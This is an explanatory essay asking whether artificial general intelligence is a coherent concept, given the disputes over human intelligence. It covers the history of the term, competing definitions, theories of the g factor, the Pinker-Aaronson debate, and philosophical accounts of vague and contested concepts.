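# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent concept when human intelligence is itself disputed?

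## What AGI means and why human intelligence is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several large companies aim to build it. The term has no agreed definition, though investors, governments and newspapers use it as if it did. Definitions differ over which tasks matter, which people set the standard, and whether a system must already have an ability or only be able to learn it.

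Psychologists have tested human intelligence for more than a century and still argue about what the tests measure. Critics of the term AGI conclude that it makes no sense to aim for an artificial version of something that has no agreed account in people. Defenders reply that people can recognize superhuman capability by its results, whatever produces it, much as aircraft flew before engineers understood lift well. Which side is right depends partly on what people have meant by AGI and partly on what psychologists dispute about human intelligence, which is less than critics often suppose.

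### Where the term came from

The term "AGI" grew out of some researchers' complaint that their colleagues had lost sight of AI's original aim, a broadly capable machine resembling a human being. By the late 1990s, the field's best-known success was Deep Blue, a program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that these researchers took up the term to return to the original aim. Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that separated researchers pursuing the real thing from those supposedly wasting their effort on games, although work on games later contributed to machine intelligence.

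*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". The people who spread the phrase did not know of his paper. Around 2001 or 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

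In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding "strong AI", the alternative term then in use. It implied that systems like Deep Blue were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also liked that "AGI" echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for general intelligence. He conceded most of what critics now say about the words, writing that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general and that, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means. He kept "AGI" because some systems are still more general than others.

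Companies later adopted the term AGI, and by 2018 OpenAI had written it into its stated mission. By September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived with its model Astra, the term had steered trillions of dollars of investment, according to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). The term's meaning had also narrowed in one respect. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell observes that definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks, narrowing first to cognitive tasks in general and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

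### What the definitions measure

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by their unit of achievement, meaning what they count as success. This is a better guide than their wording, because two definitions can both contain the phrase "human-level" even if one concerns the quality of a system's output and the other how efficiently the system learns.

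The most familiar definitions measure AI against human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls a system AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that has shaped almost all the major individual intelligence tests, and gives each a tenth of the total score. Its standard is what one educated person can typically do, not the pooled expertise of a whole economy. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, also list ten abilities, but only their list has separate headings for attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Speed makes up a tenth of the score for Hendrycks and colleagues, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because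 hardware and network connections affect it. Burnell and colleagues also use a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not address how a mind is organised. A system could qualify despite large gaps in its abilities, as long as they did not shut it out of most valuable work. The drawback is that the standard changes with the economy, since what counts as valuable work depends on prices and on what machines already do cheaply. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that the definition reduces scientific and social questions to economic metrics. OpenAI has since become less specific. Altman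 (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience, over a range of unfamiliar tasks. He rejects performance as the measure, using chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other skills. A chess program's makers can give it the skill through training data or hand-written code, and the program may be unable to learn anything else. If Chollet is right, a high score at a task is evidence of intelligence in people but may be no evidence of it in machines.

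The broadest definition comes from Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which describes intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The definition makes no comparison with people and applies to animals and machines alike. It provides a scale but no threshold, so anyone using it to announce that AGI has arrived must first decide how much intelligence counts as AGI.

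### Breadth and level

Most of these definitions combine the range of tasks a system can handle with how well it performs them, and the two can vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for everything else. People could ask the first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, almost anything, but Musser describes these early models as barely articulate.

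*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by how well they perform and how general they are. In the summary given by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" system at the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system at the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is virtuoso but narrow. Chatbots of 2024 reached only the lowest general level, "emerging", which Scientific American describes as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human over a wide range of tasks.

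The grid has more steps for level than for breadth, which it divides only into narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five degrees of generality. Breadth is also ambiguous because "generality" has several meanings in machine learning, of which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight. One of these distinguishes performing many tasks fixed in advance from being trainable for any task, a contrast close to the disagreement between Chollet and the rest.

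Claims of superhuman performance at some task, of generality and of human-level ability therefore each need their own evidence, but public discussion often merges them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, an AI that exceeds people in nearly all domains of interest. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and he and other early advocates of AGI expected machines to surpass it.

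### How test scores yield g

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Almost nobody disputes this finding, and the dispute about human intelligence starts from it. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. A correlation of 0 means that scores on two tests have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. A made-up example with four tests shows how to get a single number from these correlations.

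| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Mental rotation | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Suppose that one unobserved quantity, g, is all that any two of these tests have in common. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for pattern puzzles and 0.5 for mental rotation reproduce the whole table. For example, vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and pattern puzzles and mental rotation at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. Four numbers account for six correlations, which would not happen with six positive numbers picked at random. Squaring a test's loading gives the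 share of the variation in people's scores that is associated with g. The shares here are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, an average of about 44 per cent. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in real sets of tests.

In real tables, verbal tests correlate with one another more strongly than g alone would predict, and so do spatial tests. Psychologists therefore usually describe abilities as a hierarchy, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as verbal or spatial ability in the middle, and g at the top.

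This procedure relies on correlations, which describe how people compare with one another and do not show how a mind works. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no g to extract, but people would still talk, plan and do sums. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities and not simply to how many abilities there are. People who define AGI mostly mean the number and variety of abilities. By echoing the g factor, Goertzel therefore used "general" for two different ideas, and a dispute about g is not necessarily a dispute about breadth.

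### Rival explanations of g

Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that produces the pattern. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indices. Readings from several mediocre thermometers in different places correlate because temperature drives them all. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but no company prospers because the index is high. The question is whether g causes the correlations between test scores, as temperature does, or only summarises them, as the index does.

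Spearman took g to be like temperature and thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of mental processing, working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind) and a particular network in the brain. The best evidence for a single capacity is that g stays nearly the same across different sets of tests. Krakauer cites research in which independently constructed sets gave g factors that correlated above 0.95 with one another. We would expect this if all the tests measured the same thing, but it does not identify that thing, and as van der Maas and colleagues complain, a century of research has produced no consensus on where g comes from.

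Godfrey Thomson offered a different explanation in 1916. He proposed that any test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose arithmetic and pattern puzzles each draw on 100 unrelated processes of equal weight, and share 42 of them. Scores will then correlate at 0.42, as in the table, without any general ability. Thomson never specified the processes, which made the idea hard to apply. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues defend a modern version, process overlap theory, which specifies them more fully. They argue that many tests require processes of executive attention, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, while fewer tests require any given verbal or spatial process. No single process enters into every item on every test. The attention processes act as a bottleneck because strength in one spatial process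 can make up for weakness in another, but not for a lapse of attention. The same weakness in attention can therefore lower scores on very different tests. Critics of the overlap approach, chiefly Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, replied that some very narrow tests also load heavily on g, which is odd if a high loading comes from sampling many processes. It is uncertain how robust their evidence is.

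A newer account, mutualism, starts from development. Van der Maas and his collaborators borrowed an equation from the study of ecosystems, in which species help one another to grow:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over every j other than i

Here xᵢ is a person's current level in one ability, aᵢ is its growth rate and Kᵢ is a limit that depends on genes and environment. The first term describes how the ability would grow and level off by itself. The second adds the boost from every other ability, where Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j boosts ability i. For example, a larger vocabulary may make it easier to reason, and better reasoning may make it easier to work out what new words mean. In the simulations, the limits for different abilities are uncorrelated, so there is no common source of talent. The abilities still end up positively correlated, because a person with a high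 limit in one gains a little in the others.

van der Maas and colleagues also report a result that explains why the argument has lasted so long. If all the interactions are equally strong, the mutualism model implies exactly the same pattern of covariation among tests as a model with a single factor and equal loadings. One capacity and many cooperating abilities can therefore leave identical tables behind, and no amount of further testing at a single moment will tell them apart. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from following people as they develop.

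In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those with higher vocabulary scores made greater gains in reasoning with visual patterns, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a g model or a model based on investment theory, another account of how abilities develop. This supports mutualism, but the study covers only two abilities over a short part of life, and an observational study cannot rule out another cause of both gains. Gilles Gignac has objected that g is already stable from about age three, whereas mutualism would predict weaker correlations at that age. Van der Maas and Kan have disputed the premise of that objection.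 The explanations are not mutually exclusive, and van der Maas and colleagues allow that a central capacity, overlapping processes and mutual reinforcement may all contribute.

Other psychologists doubt that the general factor deserves so much attention. Louis Thurstone argued in 1938 for several primary mental abilities, and Howard Gardner in 1983 for multiple intelligences, each an ability to solve problems or make things that some culture values. But tests of different abilities correlate, which they would hardly do if the abilities were fully independent. Even broad group factors correlate with one another, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* notes, which is why g reappears at the top of the hierarchy. These correlations are compatible with a weaker version of the view, that two people with the same overall score can have very different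 strengths, which a single number conceals.

### What surveys of definitions found, and what psychologists agree on

Chollet reports that Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define intelligence in 1986 and got somewhat different answers from all of them. Legg and Hutter compiled the largest collection, with some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some contradict one another. Jensen considered intelligence a general factor that runs through all types of performance, while Anne Anastasi denied that it is a single, unitary ability. Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

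Legg and Hutter nevertheless thought that many of the definitions express the same idea in different words. They found three recurring features, which they combined in their own definition. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their summary is not neutral, because they were looking for common ground on which to build a formal measure, and *Intelligence across humans and machines* (2023), a later survey of definitions from psychology and computing, reports no consensus. Still, the examples partly support them. Jensen and Anastasi disagree about how the mind is structured, but they could watch the same child solve an unfamiliar problem and both call the performance intelligent.

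Experts in human intelligence also agree more on how to describe it than the long list suggests. In the 1990s, 52 of them signed a statement describing intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* reports widespread, though not unanimous, agreement with it since then. The positive manifold is among the most replicated findings in psychology, and most researchers accept that a g factor can describe it, whatever they think g is. Conway and colleagues deny that g is a general ability, but they note that g scores predict academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity.

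The meaning of the scores outside the testing room is more contentious. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that intelligence tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. Schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which almost nobody could have done a few hundred years ago, but Lupyan does not think this makes them more intelligent than the adults of that time. His objection applies to comparisons between eras and cultures, where the people tested have learned different things, and does not undermine the correlations found among people who grew up in similar conditions.

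## The argument that AGI is ill-defined

Written out in full, the critics' argument that AGI makes no sense without an agreed account of intelligence has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Definitions of AGI rely on the concept of intelligence.
2. Researchers have no agreed account of intelligence.
3. A term whose definition relies on an unexplained term has no definite meaning.
4. Therefore claims about AGI, such as the claim that it will arrive by 2030, have no definite meaning.

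Each premise is disputed. OpenAI's Charter is a counterexample to premise 1, because it defines AGI by economically valuable work and mentions intelligence only in the name. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Such definitions still have to explain what counts as "valuable" or "cognitive", but they do not depend on what causes g.

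Premise 2 has better support. Mitchell (2024) reports in *Science* that cognitive science has no rigorous definition of general intelligence and no consensus on how far people, or any other system, can have it. The reply is that psychologists agree more on how to describe intelligence than on what explains it. Opponents of premise 3 point out that useful words often come before precise definitions. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* quotes the physicist Milan Ćirković's example of number, which mathematicians could not properly define in the modern sense until the twentieth century.

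There is also a gap between premises 2 and 3, because the lack of an agreed account of intelligence doesn't mean that there is no account. There are dozens, some exact enough to be used for measurement. A sentence containing a word with several clear meanings is ambiguous, but a listener can ask which meaning the speaker intends. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and means a full score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues is making a definite claim, though a different one from someone who means AGI as defined in OpenAI's Charter. The argument therefore shows only that claims about AGI are incomplete until the speaker chooses a definition, which is a weaker conclusion than most critics who call the concept incoherent want to draw.

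### What "incoherent" can mean

MIRI quotes three AI researchers who objected when asked about the arrival of human-level AI. Pat Hayes, a former president of the field's main scientific society, did not accept the notion of human-level intelligence "as meaningful". William Uther did not think the term "well defined", and Alan Bundy did not think the concept "well formed". These similar-sounding objections could be quite different complaints. A term may be self-contradictory, refer to nothing real, have vague boundaries, be untestable, or depend on values that people do not share. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others.

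A contradiction would be the most serious flaw in the concept of AGI, because no invention could then be an AGI, just as no drawing could be a square circle. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, finds such an impossibility in the idea of a system that can solve any problem. One problem is to determine, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever, so either prediction would be wrong.

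This objection refutes a definition of AGI as success at every task, but none of the main definitions requires that. Majumdar anticipates this reply and argues that once the tasks are restricted enough to make success possible, the restriction supplies all of the definition's content, and "universal problem solver" becomes a grand name for competence in a limited field. That is a fair criticism of the word "universal". But a system that could do everything people can do at a computer would also be competent only in a limited field, and its description contains no contradiction.

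### Pinker and Aaronson on whether AGI names anything

The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AGI to "phlogiston", a term that is free of contradiction but names nothing real. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued for a version of this view in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about whether larger versions of the language model GPT-3 would lead to AGI. Aaronson published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

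Pinker thought the question ill-conceived because he considered "general intelligence" meaningless except as g, which he defends as a measure of differences between people. In his view g combines many things that make a brain efficient, such as cortical thickness and the speed of nerve signals. He compared it with horsepower, which is a meaningful quantity but does not explain how cars move. He thought most descriptions of AGI were either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", which leaves "smarter" unexplained, or mystical, such as a power to solve any problem.

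Pinker wanted a definition based on mechanism, and suggested that intelligence is something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Using information here means carrying out computations that reflect logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. He does not need premise 2, because he has an account of intelligence and thinks that AGI makes no sense on that account. A basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, or smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules. Pinker inferred that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets".

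Andrew Gauthier, a reader who commented on the exchange, identified a weak step in this reasoning. The best strategy changes with the rules, but the same player can work out a strategy for either game, and an AGI would resemble the player. Pinker also asked why anyone would care whether the best driverless car was a good babysitter. That may be a reason not to build an AGI, but it assumes the idea makes sense.

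Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. It would do ten years of Einstein's thinking in less than four days. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is a form of computation, such an AI could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson added similar copies of the mathematician John von Neumann and of Jane Austen, and supposed that together they would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. If almost anyone would call these machines superintelligent, he argued, the remaining question is whether engineers can build something like them. He did not expect real AI to copy brains, just as aircraft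 do not copy birds.

Pinker replied that Einstein was not a genius in many areas. In the early 1950s Einstein held that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker doubted that a machine producing such advice in seconds would count as superintelligent. He also argued that speed is of limited use in science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a search that runs a thousand times faster gets only about ten bits further. Scientists must also wait for experiments, however fast they think.

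Aaronson objected that his imagined AI had Einstein's talent for finding the few promising theories as well as extra speed. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who shared many of Pinker's doubts, suggested that speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 a thousandfold would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. His example shows that speed alone does not make a scientist a genius, but Aaronson had not claimed that it did.

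The following month Aaronson passed on a question from the writer Sarah Constantin, who asked why, if g measures something real in people, the scale should not continue beyond the highest human scores. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* gives Pinker's answer that g is irrelevant to AI because it exists only as a pattern in human scores. He compared g with a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but engineers cannot learn from the rating how an engine works or how to build a supercar. He added that if very high IQ scores were enough for superintelligence, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

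Pinker then wrote that anyone could define superintelligence and would recognise it on meeting it, as they would Superman. He meant that it was incoherent in the sense of not being "physically realizable", because it came from human imagination and not from an understanding of how things work. Aaronson replied that he called a concept coherent if people could recognise an instance of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, although physics forbids it. Pinker had therefore conceded that superintelligence is coherent in Aaronson's sense, and they disagreed only about whether it is possible.

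Aaronson saw no physical obstacle to intelligence beyond the human level. The width of the birth canal and the body's limited energy restricted the size of the human brain, so there is little reason to think that people are near the limit. Pinker also complained that superintelligence corresponds to no single phenomenon. Aaronson compared him to an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who cannot see why one device would play music, carry conversations between friends and do difficult calculations, all of which a digital computer does.

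Even if intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, a person has many of them at once, and Pinker never explained why a machine could not. Some of his evidence is also out of date. In 2022 he observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except as a demonstration, but people now use language models for both.

Aaronson never said what makes a system generally intelligent. His AI gets whatever generality it has from Einstein, so it is a clear example of superintelligence but does not help anyone judge a machine that exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others. People also recognize general intelligence less reliably than he assumed. Mitchell recalls that scholars once expected chess, translation and conversation each to require general human-level intelligence, but machines came to do each without it. Aaronson did suggest a way to avoid the question. If every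 AI had only a narrow goal, but for any such goal an AI could outperform the best people, human work would lose much of its purpose whether or not anyone called the machines generally intelligent.

### Blurred edges and missing tests

Aaronson's example is a clear case, and much of the argument about vagueness is over whether clear cases are enough. Uther's remark that "human level AGI" is not well defined best fits the complaint about vagueness. Majumdar supports this complaint by arguing that people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed point of comparison. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point about "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which does not specify which people, which tasks, or how much help and effort are allowed.

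The usual reply is that vague words can still be meaningful. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men plainly are. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* when arguing that AGI has already arrived. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but hold that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it. MIRI draws a parallel with self-driving cars. It is unclear whether the term covers a car guided by a buried cable, or the 1995 car that crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2 per cent of the trip. Engineers made progress without settling such questions because they could measure accidents, speed and how often a car got stuck.

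This reply works against the claim that a term with blurred edges means nothing. It is less useful for AI systems with very uneven abilities, because people who disagree about such a system may be applying different criteria, not just placing the same blurred line differently. Daniel Story pointed out an example in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Critics object that some of these tasks need a body, and Chen and colleagues answer that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story replied that the alien might well be intelligent and still not meet the definition, because it lacks human abilities such as motor control.

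In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a 145-page safety paper that called it plausible for powerful AI to arrive by 2030. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, said that AGI is too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically" (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*). A Google spokesperson replied that a strict definition was not central to the paper's argument and that its safety measures could apply to more than one definition. This is a good defence of the safety measures, since a safeguard against misuse of a powerful model is useful whatever people call the model. The forecast still needs a definition, because without one nobody can check in 2030 whether AGI has arrived.

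Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain how a vague goal leads to claims that nobody can refute. If researchers do not say in advance what a test would show, they can interpret almost any result as progress. They may also give a test a name that overstates what it measures. A high score on a benchmark for "language understanding" is evidence of understanding only if the benchmark measures it, and researchers dispute whether such benchmarks do.

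Majumdar argues that a claim about AGI can be judged only if it specifies the tasks, how much each counts, how to score them, and the limits on time, computing power and other resources. Without these, "this system is an AGI" is incomplete, like "Leeds is north" without "of London". Changing the weights alone can change whether a system qualifies. Suppose a system must succeed on 95 per cent of tasks, counted by weight, and succeeds on 97 per cent. If a single task that it always fails then receives 3 per cent of the total weight, and the other weights shrink in proportion, its success rate falls to 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94 per cent, and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar overstates the point by concluding that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can have this effect. In this example, moving less than 2 per cent of the weight cannot bring the system below 95 per cent.

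Majumdar also shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible AI system, whether it is an AGI, even after someone has specified all these things. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. By the same theorem, no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever crash, yet engineers still learn a great deal by testing software. A practical answer to Khlaaf's complaint is therefore to fix the definition, the test and the pass mark before the system takes the test. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this with their ten equally weighted abilities, though critics can still dispute the choice of abilities and the equal weighting.

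### Values and essentially contested concepts

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that facts alone cannot answer such questions. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates something. "Health" is thick because calling someone healthy describes their body and also judges it to be in good condition. Intelligence is also thick, since people call behaviour intelligent partly because they think it good or useful. A definition of AGI includes this value judgement and adds another about which machines are worth building.

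The choices behind a definition of AGI are easiest to see where definitions conflict. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee, whereas *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks. Most definitions compare a machine with an individual, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers the combined intellectual ability of humanity. Legg and Hutter measure how well a machine achieves goals, whatever they are, so a machine that turned the world into paperclips could score highly. Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing would reject that result. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, they implied that the models' weaknesses, including poor arithmetic and factual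 errors, mattered less.

One response is to treat a definition of AGI as only a shared vocabulary. *Levels of AGI* starts by offering a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that the best vocabulary for assessing risks may not be the best for measuring progress, and that anyone who designs one for risks must decide which risks matter most. To rebut them, a defender would have to show either that the facts or a purpose everyone shares determine these choices, or that all reasonable choices lead to the same conclusion about a system. A defender can also accept the point but deny that it is damaging. Doctors measure blood pressure and treat disease even though "health" is a thick concept, so a term that carries values can still have a meaning and support tests.

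Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart regard disagreement about AGI as a natural result of differing values, and want people to state those values openly and to give more of the public a say in them. In their 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more worried about what happens when people leave their values unstated. They argue that a familiar word gives the impression that everyone has the same goal, and that researchers then present political choices as technical ones. The paper also quotes a harsher critic, Mueller, who calls AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes", but its own argument does not depend on AGI being meaningless. It gives privacy as an example of a concept that benefits from disputes over its meaning, because they allow it to adapt to new technology.

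In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) introduced the idea of a concept that people can reasonably go on disputing. He observes that in most disagreements, both sides assume they agree on how to use the words. If one person says a picture is painted in oils and another says tempera, both know what each term means. But if they dispute whether the picture is a work of art, they may disagree about what makes anything art. Gallie thought that some concepts are permanently open to disputes of this kind and called them "essentially contested".

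He set out seven conditions for such a concept. It expresses approval of an achievement, the achievement has several parts, and people can describe it differently depending on which parts they rank highest. Its meaning is open to revision as circumstances change. Rival users know that others contest their use. They all trace the concept to an original example whose authority they accept, and their competition helps to sustain or improve on what that example achieved. The shared example distinguishes a dispute about one concept from confusion caused by using one word for unrelated things.

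Aguilera Briones applied this account to AGI in 2026 and found that several of the conditions fit. "Intelligence" is a term of approval, it has many parts, new cases can change its use, and the rival parties know that they disagree. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether those parties share an original example. Human beings are the obvious candidate, and Chen and colleagues treat them as an example of general intelligence, but the AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that people have it.

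Aguilera Briones predicts from even this partial fit that better AI will not end the argument by itself. The reception of GPT-4 in 2023 supports the prediction. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in the model, their critics largely agreed about what it could do but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. The prediction is most plausible for systems that meet some definitions of AGI and not others. If a machine met all of them, people with different values could agree that it was an AGI without settling which definition was best.

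## Whether a term needs a theory behind it

The critics' argument depends on its third premise, that a term has no definite meaning if its definition relies on something nobody has explained. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) comes close to this premise. It argues that general intelligence has many definitions but no plausible theory, and that researchers need a theory. Like Chollet, it denies that winning at chess is evidence of general intelligence, because a program can win by a method suited to games, such as searching a tree of possible moves.

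That is a good reason to want a theory before predicting what else a machine can do, but a weaker reason to call the term meaningless. Scientists have talked successfully about things long before they could explain them, and have also built detailed theories about things that do not exist.

### Words that people used before defining them

The examples of numbers and self-driving cars come from a 2013 post for MIRI by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. He also gave the example of the square root of minus one, which shortened mathematicians' work and gave correct results, so they used it for about two hundred years without knowing what it could mean. The vehicles he considered ranged from a modified 1955 Studebaker, which could steer itself only if someone had programmed each turn in advance, to Google's cars, which by 2013 had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control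 without an accident.

These examples show that a word can do without a definition, but in each case something else kept its users in agreement. Everyone who added seven and five got twelve, whatever they thought a number was. Everyone knew what driving a car involved because people already did it, and they could recognize a crash however they defined driving. AGI needs something similar to keep its users in agreement, and Muehlhauser partly concedes this when he says that the term is useless if it carries no information. In a follow-up post, MIRI's *What is AGI?*, he therefore listed four provisional tests, including making coffee in an unfamiliar house and doing people's jobs, and expected to replace his own choice within 20 years.

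The same post quotes researchers who shared the old belief that chess required general intelligence. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They did warn that there might be a trick to chess, as unlike human thought as a wheel is unlike a leg. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people very close to an ultra-intelligent machine. Chess programs later proved the belief wrong, so the rough idea was definite enough for experience to correct it.

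### Fixing a word by examples

In the 1970s the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke explained how a word can refer to something definite before anyone knows what that thing is. People point to samples, such as the liquid in a glass or a river, and use "water" for whatever is the same kind of stuff. Kripke called this first step an initial baptism. Later speakers pick up the word from earlier ones, as deRosset (2011) explains in notes on Kripke's lectures. The feel, look and taste of water help people find samples, but they do not define the word. Gray describes how Kripke extended the method to the word "light", which refers to whatever in the outside world affects our eyes in a certain way.

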